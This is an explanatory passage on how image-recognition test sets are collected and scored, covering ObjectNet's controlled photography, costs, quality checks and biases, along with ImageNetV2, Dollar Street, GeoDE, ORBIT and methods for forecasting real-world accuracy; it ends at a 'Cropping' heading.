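Barbu and colleagues gave workers only a name or description of one to four words for each object. They decided against showing an example, though that is the simplest way to ask for a photograph. A worker who has just seen a picture of a wooden dining chair may look for the most similar chair in the house, and if thousands of workers did the same, the dataset would contain mostly one typical kind of chair.

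This made it much harder to explain how to turn the object. The instructions therefore showed a plain box in place of the object, with labels on the faces that matter for that class, such as the front and top of a chair. Two labelled directions at right angles are enough to fix a rotation. An object that looks the same all the way round its axis needs only one, and a ball needs none.

A worker went through these steps for each photograph:

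1. Scan a QR code to move the task from the computer to a phone.
2. Pick an object from ten choices, or ask for ten others, and confirm that an object matching the description is available.
3. Watch an animation in which the box starts in a common pose, such as a chair facing the viewer with its top upward, and turns to the requested one.
4. Watch a second animation that shows where to hold the camera.
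5. Take the object to the requested room and pose it.
6. Line the object up with the box, which the app now draws over the camera image in its final position, and take the photograph.
7. Confirm that the picture shows the right kind of object and isn't too blurry.

Barbu and colleagues found that workers needed the animation to understand the pose. Workers also needed the box on the camera image because people can't reliably remember a rotation while they walk to another room. In about a third of the trials, the app also showed a three-dimensional car turned the requested way. The car helped workers because it has an obvious front and top, and it didn't suggest what their own object should look like because ObjectNet has no cars.

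Some details took a lot of testing. Naming the parts of an object so that everyone labels the same face is difficult, and workers disagreed so much about forks and spoons that the team showed them rough sketches instead. Using a cube for every class confused people, so the team gave each class a box of roughly suitable proportions and told workers to ignore the proportions when lining up the object. Both the labels and the boxes slightly favour certain objects. For example, a worker asked to point the front of a chair in a particular direction may avoid a round, stool-like chair with no clear front.

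The instructions also let workers choose where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. They didn't say how to keep the object in an awkward position, so some workers held it and others propped it up. Workers turned soft objects such as T-shirts to match the box but could fold or crumple them in any way.

### Offering rare objects more often

Workers could photograph only objects they owned, so if the app had offered every class equally often, the most common objects would have dominated the dataset. Barbu and colleagues corrected for this by offering classes in inverse proportion to their frequency.

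For example, suppose that 90 percent of workers have a mug, 10 percent have a French press, and everyone who has the object they are offered photographs it. Offering each object 100 times would produce 90 photos of mugs and 10 of French presses. It would take 900 offers of the French press to get 90 photos of it too. In practice, workers chose from ten objects at a time, so the team could only make some objects more likely to be photographed. The classes still came out fairly even, with about 160 images on average and a standard deviation of 44.

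Classes with equal numbers of images can still differ in variety. If few workers own a French press and the app keeps offering it to them, the same French press may appear in many images. The toy photographs of Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns more from new objects than from new views of the same object. Repeated objects also weaken a test set, because one odd French press can lower the score for the whole class. A collector should limit how many pictures of a class each worker can submit and store an anonymous worker number with every image, so that others can count how many homes each class comes from.

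Having the same number of images in each class also makes the dataset less representative of daily life, where people see far more forks than French presses. To estimate accuracy in a particular home, users would have to weight each class by how often its objects appear there.

### What the photographs cost

Barbu and colleagues estimate that each object took a worker about 1.5 minutes, and the average pay was 10 dollars an hour, which comes to 25 cents per photograph. The workers submitted 95,824 photographs, which took about 2,400 hours in total. If the team paid for all of them, the collection would have cost about 24,000 dollars, or about 48 cents for each of the 50,000 images kept in the dataset.

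If each photograph costs c and the team rejects a share r of them, each image kept costs c / (1 − r). Reducing the rejected share from 48 to 20 percent would lower the cost per kept image from 48 to 31 cents. Collecting one usable image for each of the 187,800 combinations would cost about 90,000 dollars at ObjectNet's rejection rate.

These figures cover only the photographers' pay. They exclude the platform's fees, the wages of the people who checked the images and the years of design work, which probably cost more than the photographs did. At ten seconds per image, checking 95,824 images takes about 266 hours.

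The rate of ten dollars an hour also dates from 2019, so a new budget shouldn't use it without review. Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk for full-time work, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that its tasks were typically underpaid, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. At 20 dollars an hour, each image kept would cost about 96 cents.

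Anyone repeating the collection also needs a different source of workers. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the platform's permanent closing date. ObjectNet drew on 5,982 workers from Mechanical Turk, where, by Kauffman's account, more than 500,000 had once signed up. A replacement has to reach thousands of separate homes and let people use their own phones. A small group of well-trained photographers would make fewer mistakes, but they would also have access to fewer homes and fewer of the required objects, such as French presses.

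### Checking the photographs

People checked every image by hand, and about 48 percent failed. Barbu and colleagues give three main causes, as shares of all the photographs:

| Problem | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a screen instead of an object | 23% |
| Taken at a site where many workers share the same rooms | 20% |
| Wrong room, a visible face or other private information | 10% |

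The shares add up to 53 percent because some photographs had more than one problem. Nearly all of the last group showed the wrong room, since faces appeared in only 0.2 percent of photographs and other private information in 0.03 percent.

Photographs of screens could have distorted the results most. A worker without a teapot could photograph a web picture of one on a monitor, and the app's questions about the right object and blur wouldn't detect it. Web pictures reflect the photographic habits that ObjectNet was meant to avoid. Barbu and colleagues found that classifiers recognised most of these photographs of screens very easily, so a test set with many of them would overstate how well classifiers perform.

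Some companies employ Mechanical Turk workers in one place, so hundreds of photographs could show the same kitchen under different worker accounts. The team removed these photographs even if each one followed the instructions. Someone who checked only one image at a time would miss the repetition, so a collector should also compare the surroundings across workers.

MIT News reports that other workers took unsuitable photographs because they were trying to help. Some put labels on their objects, placed them on white backgrounds or otherwise tried to make the photographs more attractive. Written labels are especially bad because a model that can read text could name the object without recognising it.

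The checkers had to remove mistakes without removing difficult images. If they had rejected every photograph in which they couldn't immediately recognise the object, the dataset would contain only pictures that are easy for people, and comparisons between people and models would be unfair to the models. Barbu and colleagues therefore told the checkers to reject an image only if it clearly broke the rules.

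When a picture is hard to recognise, researchers can judge whether to trust its label by looking at the same worker's other photographs. Workers who understood the task did it almost perfectly, while those who didn't got almost every photograph wrong. A strange blob labelled "can opener" is therefore probably a can opener if the worker's other pictures are correct. Checking each worker's first few photographs before offering more work could also save money.

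Rejecting photographs can undo some of the randomisation. Suppose the app asks for 40 photographs of plates in kitchens and 40 in bedrooms, but half of the workers asked for a bedroom photograph take it in the kitchen instead. The checkers reject those 20 photographs, which leaves 40 plates in kitchens and 20 in bedrooms. A kitchen background is again a clue that the object is a plate, even though the requests were balanced and every remaining label is correct. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected data can skew the distributions. Researchers can correct this by counting the accepted images in each condition during collection and requesting the missing ones again.

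### Keeping test images out of training

ObjectNet has no training set because images collected together tend to share features that people don't notice and large models can exploit. According to the dataset page, its licence also forbids anyone to use ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model. Barbu and colleagues let both researchers and companies use the images free of charge, under terms based on Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, a standard licence that requires users to credit the source. Besides the ban on tuning, they add the condition that anyone who posts individual images on the web must leave their red border in place.

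The first condition rules out fine-tuning, which Barbu and colleagues think encourages models to fit the quirks of particular datasets. They made one exception for their own experiments. The condition doesn't stop a developer from training 100 models, testing them all on ObjectNet and publishing the best score. This can also fit a model to the test set, even though no parameters are tuned on ObjectNet images. To address this, Barbu and colleagues propose collecting a new ObjectNet regularly. Their automated platform makes this possible, though it would now have to run on another marketplace.

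The solid red border around ObjectNet's pictures helps keep developers from training on them by accident. Developers build training sets by downloading enormous numbers of web pictures, some of which come from published test sets. For example, researchers found that ImageNet shares images with a well-known dataset of birds, which cast doubt on some results. Anyone who finds an ObjectNet picture can tell from the border that it belongs to a test set, then use a reverse image search to identify which one.

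Such leaks are common. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test images in large training sets. They used CLIP to convert each image to a list of numbers and looked for pairs whose lists were nearly the same. Every test set they examined shared images with the training sets. Identical copies usually made up less than 3 percent of a test set, and near-identical ones up to 7 percent. The true figures could be higher because the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false matches. They didn't examine ObjectNet.

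Researchers disagree about how much these leaks matter. Ramos and colleagues report a pronounced effect on scores. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, found that overlap raised CLIP's accuracy by at most 0.6 percent on any of 35 datasets. The share of leaked images limits how much they can change a total score. If a model would normally get 60 percent right but gets all the leaked images right, a 3 percent leak adds 1.2 points and a 10 percent leak adds 4. These gains are small next to a drop of 40 points, but they could change the order of two models with similar scores.

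The CLIP paper found no overlap with ObjectNet, because ObjectNet's photographs were newer than CLIP's training data. Developers who train on later web pictures can't rely on this, since ObjectNet has been public since 2019. They have to look for the border or search for copies before resizing the images. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a two-pixel border to about a fifth of a pixel, which is practically invisible. Cropping removes the border altogether, so it only helps developers who check for it first.

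People who run the test have to remove the border first. The paper and the licence both describe it as one pixel wide, but according to the dataset page, the original files have a two-pixel border. Trimming only one pixel would leave a thin red frame around every test image.

### Biases that remain

ObjectNet's photographs show only things that people keep indoors and can easily pick up. Barbu and colleagues note that this rules out objects that are very large, very small, fixed to a wall or dangerous. The dataset also has no broken or cut objects, because they couldn't ask people to damage their belongings. A good score on ObjectNet is therefore not evidence that a model can recognize cars, trees or smashed plates.

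The objects also vary in ways that the team didn't control. The photographs may not cover all the shapes and textures of a class. MIT News points out that some ripe oranges are green and the bananas come in different sizes, because many workers lived outside the United States. This adds variety, but the team didn't randomize countries the way it randomized rooms. If workers in one country owned most of the woks, features of homes in that country would become a clue that the object is a wok.

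A worker's hand in the photo is another possible clue to what the object is. A person can lay a frying pan on a table but may have to hold it to show it standing on its edge. Small objects are easier to hold than large ones, so a classifier could use a visible hand to rule out benches and nightstands. A NeurIPS reviewer of Barbu and colleagues' paper objected that the procedure introduces its own biases because it leads to objects in unnatural positions or in somebody's hand. Researchers running a new collection could treat support as a fourth control and choose at random whether the worker holds the object or props it up. Even recording which one the worker did would let others measure the effect.

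Rotation is the least reliable of the three controls. Workers got objects to within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation, depending on the axis. If 50 points are spread evenly over a sphere, neighbouring points are about 30 degrees apart, so an object that is 20 degrees off can be closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the requested one, but ObjectNet still labels it with the requested one. This mixing makes the differences between neighbouring rotations look smaller than they are, so an analysis of rotation should group them into a few broad positions.

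Some objects are also easier to turn than others, so the poses in the final photographs still depend partly on the object's class. Barbu and colleagues expect the true distribution of rotations to be more skewed than the distributions of rooms and viewpoints.

Another reviewer suggested using phones' built-in augmented reality software, such as Apple's ARKit or Google's ARCore, which places virtual objects in a live camera image. Both track how the phone moves through a room, so an app could measure the camera's angle instead of relying on the worker to judge 45 degrees. The object's rotation is harder to measure because the software can't identify the front of an unfamiliar chair. But the worker could turn a virtual box until it fitted the chair, and the app could then store the actual rotation. This would make the labels more accurate, and the team could keep photographs that missed the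 requested rotation.

The same reviewer wanted further evidence before accepting that ObjectNet was a better test than ImageNet, and proposed training a model on ObjectNet and testing it on ImageNet to see how varied the photographs are. ObjectNet's licence forbids other researchers from doing this. A collector who wants to allow such checks could set aside some images for training from the start, but would lose some of the protection that a dataset used only for testing provides.

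### Clutter and occlusion

The reviewer who objected to the held objects also criticised the lack of controls for clutter and occlusion (when something in front of an object hides part of it). ObjectNet's makers had left out both on purpose, to keep the pictures easy apart from the three controls. This makes a wrong answer easier to interpret, because a cushion covering half of the chair can't be the cause. But many real homes have more clutter and occlusion than ObjectNet, so a classifier that does well on it may still fail to recognise a mug partly hidden by a cereal box.

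Adding occlusion is harder than adding a room to the list. The easy method is to cover part of an existing photograph with a grey square or a pasted object. In preliminary experiments for *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that models adapt to this fairly easily but not to real occlusion. They suspect that a pasted shape's clear outline lets a model separate it from the object behind it. The boundary between a real blanket and the chair under it is often hard to see.

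Mayo and colleagues planned a version of ObjectNet with real occlusion and new controls for how much of the object is hidden and whether the hidden part is an important landmark. The second control is necessary because equal amounts of occlusion can have very different effects. For example, hiding a tenth of a mug may cover the handle or only a patch of plain china. Workers would need instructions for placing two objects, since the labelled box used to explain a rotation doesn't show how much of one object to hide behind the other.

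Lu, one of the planners, later studied artificial occlusion in more detail in *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions* (2023), masking different shares of an image with patterns that ranged from large blocks to fine specks. Both people and models had the most trouble with medium-sized patches. Fine-tuning on masked images made models considerably more accurate, which fits the earlier finding that they adapt to artificial occlusion, but Lu suspects that the fine-tuned models rely on different features. When an algorithm chose which pixels to hide, hiding less than 10 percent of them was enough to make a classifier mislabel the image. A collector who substitutes masks for real occlusion should therefore report the size and position of the patches as well as the total area they cover.

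## Other ways to collect a test set: repeating the recipe, or sampling real homes and regions

Random conditions like ObjectNet's help show what a classifier relies on, but other questions need other test sets. To check whether an ImageNet score holds up on new pictures of the same sort, a developer can repeat ImageNet's collection process. A company that wants to know how often its classifier will be right in customers' homes needs pictures representative of what those customers photograph.

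People took ObjectNet's pictures in real homes, but the dataset isn't a sample of ordinary life. Only one of its 50 rotations is fully upright, so in a typical class only about three objects stand the normal way up. A representative test set has to match the joint distribution of conditions and classes found in use, P(condition, class). That usually conflicts with controlling for conditions such as the room, since real toasters are in kitchens far more often than real pillows are.

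### Repeating ImageNet's recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept only pictures from about the same years as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers looked at 48 pictures at a time and selected the ones that showed a given class. The set has 10,000 pictures, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

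Classifiers typically scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set. The best one fell from 83 to 72 percent in top-1 accuracy and from 96 to 90 percent in top-5, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point.

Another possible cause of the drop in accuracy was overuse of the old validation pictures, on which researchers had compared models for years. If overuse were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that overuse got worse over time, though it could still have contributed equally to every model's drop.

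The remaining possible explanation was the pictures themselves. At least ten workers had judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it as showing its class. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test set from the same candidates and checked the labels by hand. They then compared average accuracy on each version with average accuracy on the original validation pictures, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

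| How the team chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| From those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Choosing different correctly labelled pictures thus changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks in the experiment. Classifiers also do better on pictures whose labels nearly everyone confirms. But the first row is puzzling, because accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though the matched pictures were supposed to be as easy to confirm as ImageNet's.

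### How noisy votes made the copy harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. They compare it to sorting two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the trick coins, keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times. Both sets now have the same record, but the fair coins were only lucky and will land heads half the time in later flips.

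Ten votes on a picture are as noisy as ten flips of a coin. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of voting, whereas the new candidates came straight from Flickr and were poorer on average. If eight out of ten workers select a picture from each group, the Flickr picture is more likely to have been lucky. In a simplified model, matching with n votes per picture produces a mixture in which a share

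n / (n + k)

of the set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. The number k depends on how much the pictures vary. With k = 4, ten votes leave 29 percent of the set no better than unfiltered candidates, and 40 votes leave 9 percent.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was now 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, so ImageNetV2 was harder. They then gave more weight to its easier pictures until its mix of easy and hard pictures matched ImageNet's, which cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because even 40 votes are somewhat noisy, they also modeled the noise statistically, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Harder pictures therefore accounted for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

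The cause of the remaining 3.6 points is unclear. Possible causes include some overuse of the old pictures, a real difference between the two sets, and a change in workers' standards over the years. ImageNet's pictures had passed both the old and new standards, while ImageNetV2's had passed only the new ones. Some workers also select pictures more freely than others, which the model doesn't account for.

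A collector who matches pictures by workers' votes should use one group of workers to choose the pictures and another to check the match. Checking with the same votes always makes the match look better than it is.

Newer models still score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. *SigLIP 2* (2025) presents a family of models that, like CLIP, match pictures with text. They can do zero-shot classification, labelling a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on labelled examples for the task. The largest version gets 85.0 percent on ImageNet and 79.8 percent on ImageNetV2. But even a perfect score on ImageNetV2 would be little evidence of how well a model would work in a household robot, because ImageNetV2's pictures also come from Flickr.

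### Photographs from richer and poorer homes

Dollar Street began as a project to show how people live on different incomes. Photographers visited families around the world and took pictures of the same list of things in each home, such as the soap, the stove and the toothbrushes. Each picture is labeled with the country and the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six recognition systems on pictures from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. The systems used different lists of labels, so people judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the object. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than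 for homes with monthly incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labeled the soap in one home in Nepal as food.

Some of the objects look different in poorer homes, and some are in different places. If a home has no bathroom, the toothbrush is kept somewhere else, so a classifier that relies on a bathroom background to recognize toothbrushes will do worse there. DeVries and colleagues also found that ImageNet and two other large datasets have few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia. Searching in English adds to this, because Flickr returns visibly different pictures for the same word in Hindi. ImageNet's translated queries didn't include Hindi.

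Part of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its purpose, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A classifier that answers "straw mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. The project therefore added each object's ordinary name and a description of its function, such as "object used for sleeping". Anyone who uses Dollar Street has to decide whether their product should give an object's name or its function. The people who judged the answers for DeVries and colleagues all lived in the United States, though the researchers thought this had very little effect.

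The accuracy gap between income groups persists in newer models. The largest version of *SigLIP 2* gets 57.2 percent on Dollar Street with zero-shot classification, and its accuracy differs by 28 points between the best and worst income groups. This gap can't be directly compared with the 10-point gap in the older test, which accepted any of five answers and used people to judge them. The previous generation of the same models had much the same gap as SigLIP 2. *STAMP* (2026) tests a way of predicting how well models will do on new kinds of data. On a small set of Dollar Street pictures, the models rated best were more accurate for every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes.

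Dollar Street covers many kinds of home, but it isn't a representative sample of the world's homes. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), 4,704 of the dataset's 38,479 pictures come from India and 45 from Canada. Accuracy averaged over all the pictures therefore isn't the accuracy for any particular population, and a breakdown by country or income is more useful.

### Buying photographs from six regions

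Instead of visiting families, which is slow, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to photograph objects around them for *GeoDE*. They collected 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 people, with roughly equal numbers from six regions, through Appen, a company that recruits online workers. Each worker could send up to three pictures of a class, each showing a different object. This rule prevents pictures of the same French press from filling a class, a risk in ObjectNet.

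The pictures cost $1.08 each, including pay for the people who checked them. ObjectNet's pictures cost about $0.48 each, not counting the checking. The wording of the requests also mattered here, as the team received too few pictures of stoves until it explained that any cooking surface would do.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for CLIP and for a classifier whose last layer the team trained on ImageNet pictures.

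| Classifier | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | West Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 |

Both models do best in Europe and worst in Africa, where they score about 7 points lower. The regional gaps are far larger for some individual classes. CLIP recognised 95 percent of stoves in the Americas but 67 percent in East Asia, and over 88 percent of fences in Europe but 60 percent in Africa.

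Training on pictures from the right places improves accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced most of the ImageNet pictures in a training set with pictures from GeoDE, keeping the total number of pictures the same. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose from 66.9 to 87.8 percent. Much of that gain could come from training and testing on pictures collected in the same way, so they also tested the classifiers trained with and without GeoDE on Dollar Street. Accuracy rose less there, from 60 to 69 percent, but a shared collection method can't explain that gain.

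GeoDE represents the variety of objects in the world better than it represents how they will appear on camera. The team asked for well-lit, unblurred photos with nothing in front of the object and the object filling at least a quarter of the picture. The team also chose classes likely to look different from place to place, which probably makes the regional gaps larger than they would be for a random list of household objects.

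On the other hand, people who take paid tasks on a phone are unlikely to include members of the poorest households, and most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. This may be why GeoDE is so much easier than Dollar Street. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* that the best CLIP model they tested had a regional gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. The largest SigLIP 2 model gets 95.7 percent on GeoDE and 57.2 percent on Dollar Street, though the two datasets also have different classes.

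*GeoDiv* (2026) used a model to rate pictures for signs of local culture, on a scale where 1 means a generic, global look. GeoDE's pictures averaged 1.87, while pictures from an image generator averaged 3.28, perhaps because generators exaggerate national clichés. GeoDE's low rating could reflect how alike many homes have become, or who took the photographs. A classifier's high score on GeoDE doesn't prove that it works equally well everywhere.

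### Letting the future users hold the camera

A blind person using a phone to find their keys will point it differently from a sighted person, so Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *ORBIT*, asked blind and low-vision people to collect the data. Seventy-seven of them recorded 3,822 videos of 486 of their own objects, including remote controls, wallets, guide canes and Braille readers. The team chose video because people who can't see the screen are more likely to capture the object that way, and with less effort than repeatedly trying to photograph it.

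ORBIT tests a recogniser that its owner can teach. The owner films each object alone, in what the dataset calls a clean video, and the recogniser learns from these examples. It then has to name the object in every frame of a new video. Four learning methods got 65 to 71 percent of the frames right when the new videos were also clean, but only 50 to 54 percent when they showed the object among other things. The object was out of the frame about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect recogniser would have scored about 95 percent. These figures aren't comparable with ImageNet scores, because the recogniser only chooses among one person's objects, at most 12 of them.

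Accuracy also varied widely between users, which an average doesn't show. With one method, it was as low as 25 percent for some users. Massiceti and colleagues therefore grouped the results by user, and a company selling such a tool would want to do the same. The researchers' sample is limited because the collectors lived in high-income countries and the benchmark leaves out people who didn't record enough videos.

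*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 versions of CLIP on pictures from blind and low-vision people and on pictures from the web. The first group included ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, whose 8,900 photographs come from an app that answers blind people's questions about what is in front of them. Accuracy was 15 points lower on average for the first group, and the gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points. Poor lighting and hidden objects were part of the reason, and so were the kinds of objects shown. In the clean ORBIT videos, CLIP recognised 58.9 percent of ordinary objects but 41.8 percent of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. ObjectNet has no guide canes, so randomly rotating its mugs and chairs could not have revealed this difference.

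VizWiz is closer to real use than ORBIT, because people took its photographs to get an answer, not to contribute to a dataset. ORBIT's advantage is that the objects' owners supplied the labels. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reuses 1,069 ORBIT clips to test language models that can also process video.

For a robot, the equivalent is to collect images with its own camera. *Are we done with object recognition?* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2017) did this with the iCub, a humanoid robot. A person held each of 200 household objects in front of the robot and said the object's name while the robot followed the object and recorded it. In four of the five recordings, the person changed mainly one thing: the rotation in the plane of the image, the rotation in depth, the distance or the background. In the fifth, the person moved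 the object freely, as if showing it to a child. Developers can measure accuracy on the free recording and use the others to investigate the errors. However, all the recordings come from one location, so the dataset represents the robot's camera much better than it represents people's homes.

Wang and colleagues also recorded rotations and free movement for Toybox. They always filmed against an off-white wall, so the set includes natural movement but is a poor sample of backgrounds.

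Fair samples of homes remain rare because they are hard to collect. *Break Out the Silverware* (2025) tests whether models can guess where a household keeps things like spoons and painkillers, which required pictures of kitchens. The researchers found that pictures of homes often contain personal things that are hard to anonymise, and that recruiting enough volunteers for broad coverage was impractical. They developed their method on public kitchen pictures and kept a small set from participants' homes for the final test. A company with a limited budget could do the same.

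### Turning accuracy by condition into a forecast

A test set doesn't have to mirror real use if it records the conditions in each picture. The expected accuracy in use is

Σ P(c) × A(c),

where the sum runs over all conditions c, P(c) is how often condition c occurs in use, and A(c) is the accuracy in that condition. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A classifier is tested on equal numbers of chairs in three positions, and two customers want to know how well it will work for them.

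| Position of the chair | Accuracy | Share in the test set | Share in a family home | Share in a storage room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 90% | 33.3% | 95% | 30% |
| On its side | 50% | 33.3% | 4% | 20% |
| Upside down | 40% | 33.3% | 1% | 50% |

The classifier's score on the test set is the plain average, 60 percent. For the same classifier, the forecast is 0.95 × 90 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 40, or 87.9 percent, in the family home and 27 + 10 + 20, or 57 percent, in the storage room. Engstrom and colleagues also used this formula, with selection frequency as the condition.

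The customer can estimate P(c) by taking a few hundred random pictures from the device and counting how many show each condition, without labelling the objects. *Mandoline* (2021) automates this step. The user defines groups of pictures that might matter, such as dark ones, and the method compares how common they are in the labelled test pictures and in unlabelled pictures from the intended use. It then reweights the test results to match the intended use.

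The forecast is only as good as A(c) in the common conditions, but most pictures in a controlled set show rare ones. In ObjectNet, a forecast for chairs in a family home would depend almost entirely on the three or so upright chairs, so pooling the upright objects from all classes would be safer.

Conditions can also interact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier recognises 90 percent of upright chairs in bright rooms and 80 percent in dark ones, but 70 percent of toppled chairs in bright rooms and only 10 percent in dark ones. If the test set has equal numbers of all four, accuracy is 85 percent for upright chairs and 40 percent for toppled ones. Now suppose a robot has to tidy a dark hall where 80 percent of the chairs have fallen over. A forecast from position alone is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 40 = 49 percent, but the correct answer is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent. The customer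 therefore needs A(c) for each combination of position and light, and the number of combinations grows quickly, as it did in ObjectNet.

If the test set has no photographs of a condition, A(c) can't be measured for it, and the formula can give only a range for overall accuracy. Suppose 10 percent of the pictures the classifier is used on show partly hidden objects, the test set has none, and accuracy on everything else is 80 percent. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72 percent, if the classifier misses every partly hidden object, to 82 percent, if it gets them all right. Reweighting can't narrow this range, but a few hundred new photographs of partly hidden objects could.

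A less obvious problem is that the same condition, such as "kitchen", can cover different scenes in the test and in use. The formula assumes that objects are as easy to recognize in the test kitchens as in the customer's. The Dollar Street results make that doubtful if the test kitchens are in rich countries and the customer's isn't. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) describes one way to add detail to the conditions after the pictures are collected. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of its class and noted differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden.

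### Choosing a method for the question at hand

Repeating the original recipe for collecting a test set is useful when someone doubts an old score, for instance because thousands of researchers have tuned their models on the same pictures. The new pictures should differ from the old ones as little as possible, but ImageNetV2 shows that this is hard to achieve even with the original instructions.

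Randomising suits a developer who wants to know what a classifier relies on and how to improve it. If accuracy falls when chairs lie on their sides, training on more pictures of such chairs may help, even if they are rare in daily life.

To estimate accuracy in use, a buyer needs a sample from the intended users, taken with the intended device and broken down by ways those users may differ, such as region, income or eyesight. But a fair sample has few examples of rare conditions. In the invented family home, 1,000 pictures of chairs would include about ten that are upside down, and the margin of error on those would be around 30 points. If mistakes on upside-down chairs are serious, it makes sense to photograph another 200 of them, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. The formula can then give them a 1 percent weight in the overall forecast.

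## Scoring a classifier on ObjectNet and measuring the drop

A classifier's accuracy on ObjectNet depends partly on the tester's choices, such as how to crop the photographs and which answers to count as correct. The crop alone can change a network's score by more than six points. Comparing two published scores therefore requires knowing how each was measured.

### The original result

Barbu and colleagues measured the drop of 40 to 45 points, in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy, on six ImageNet-trained classifiers that were among the best of their years: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). With 18,574 photographs in the overlap classes, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

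Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet. Each point gained on ImageNet came with roughly one point on ObjectNet, so the gap stayed about the same. If that pattern continued, a classifier with a perfect ImageNet score would get only 55 to 60 percent on ObjectNet.

Accuracy varies so much between classes that the average is a poor guide to any particular class. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29 percent overall, but 60 to 80 percent on classes such as plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5 percent on French presses, pitchers and plates. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, also found that safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network he ran on the whole photographs. The safety pin photographs show a single pin, often in somebody's hand and at about the same distance from the camera.

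### The steps

To score an ImageNet-trained classifier, a tester has to:

1. Remove the red border from each photograph.
2. Resize and crop the photograph to the size the network expects, usually 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Rescale the colour values in the same way as during the network's training.
4. Run the network and save its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet labels.
5. Translate the ImageNet labels into ObjectNet's overlap classes.
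6. Decide whether the network may answer with any of the 1,000 labels or only with those of the overlap classes.
7. Count the correct answers and average them over images or over classes.
8. Do the same with ImageNet's validation images of the same classes, and subtract the ObjectNet accuracy from the result.

The first step depends on which copy of the dataset the tester has. *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, a smaller copy, shrinks the larger photographs to 720 pixels on the shorter side and replaces the original two-pixel border with a one-pixel border.

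The last step is to subtract ObjectNet accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, and both must cover the same classes because some classes are harder than others. Barbu and colleagues found the overlap classes slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. Suppose a classifier gets 76 percent on all of ImageNet, 73 percent on ImageNet's images of the overlap classes and 31 percent on ObjectNet. The accuracy drop is 73 minus 31, or 42 points. Subtracting from 76 would give 45, but three of those points would come from the difference in classes rather than in how people took the photographs.

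### Cropping

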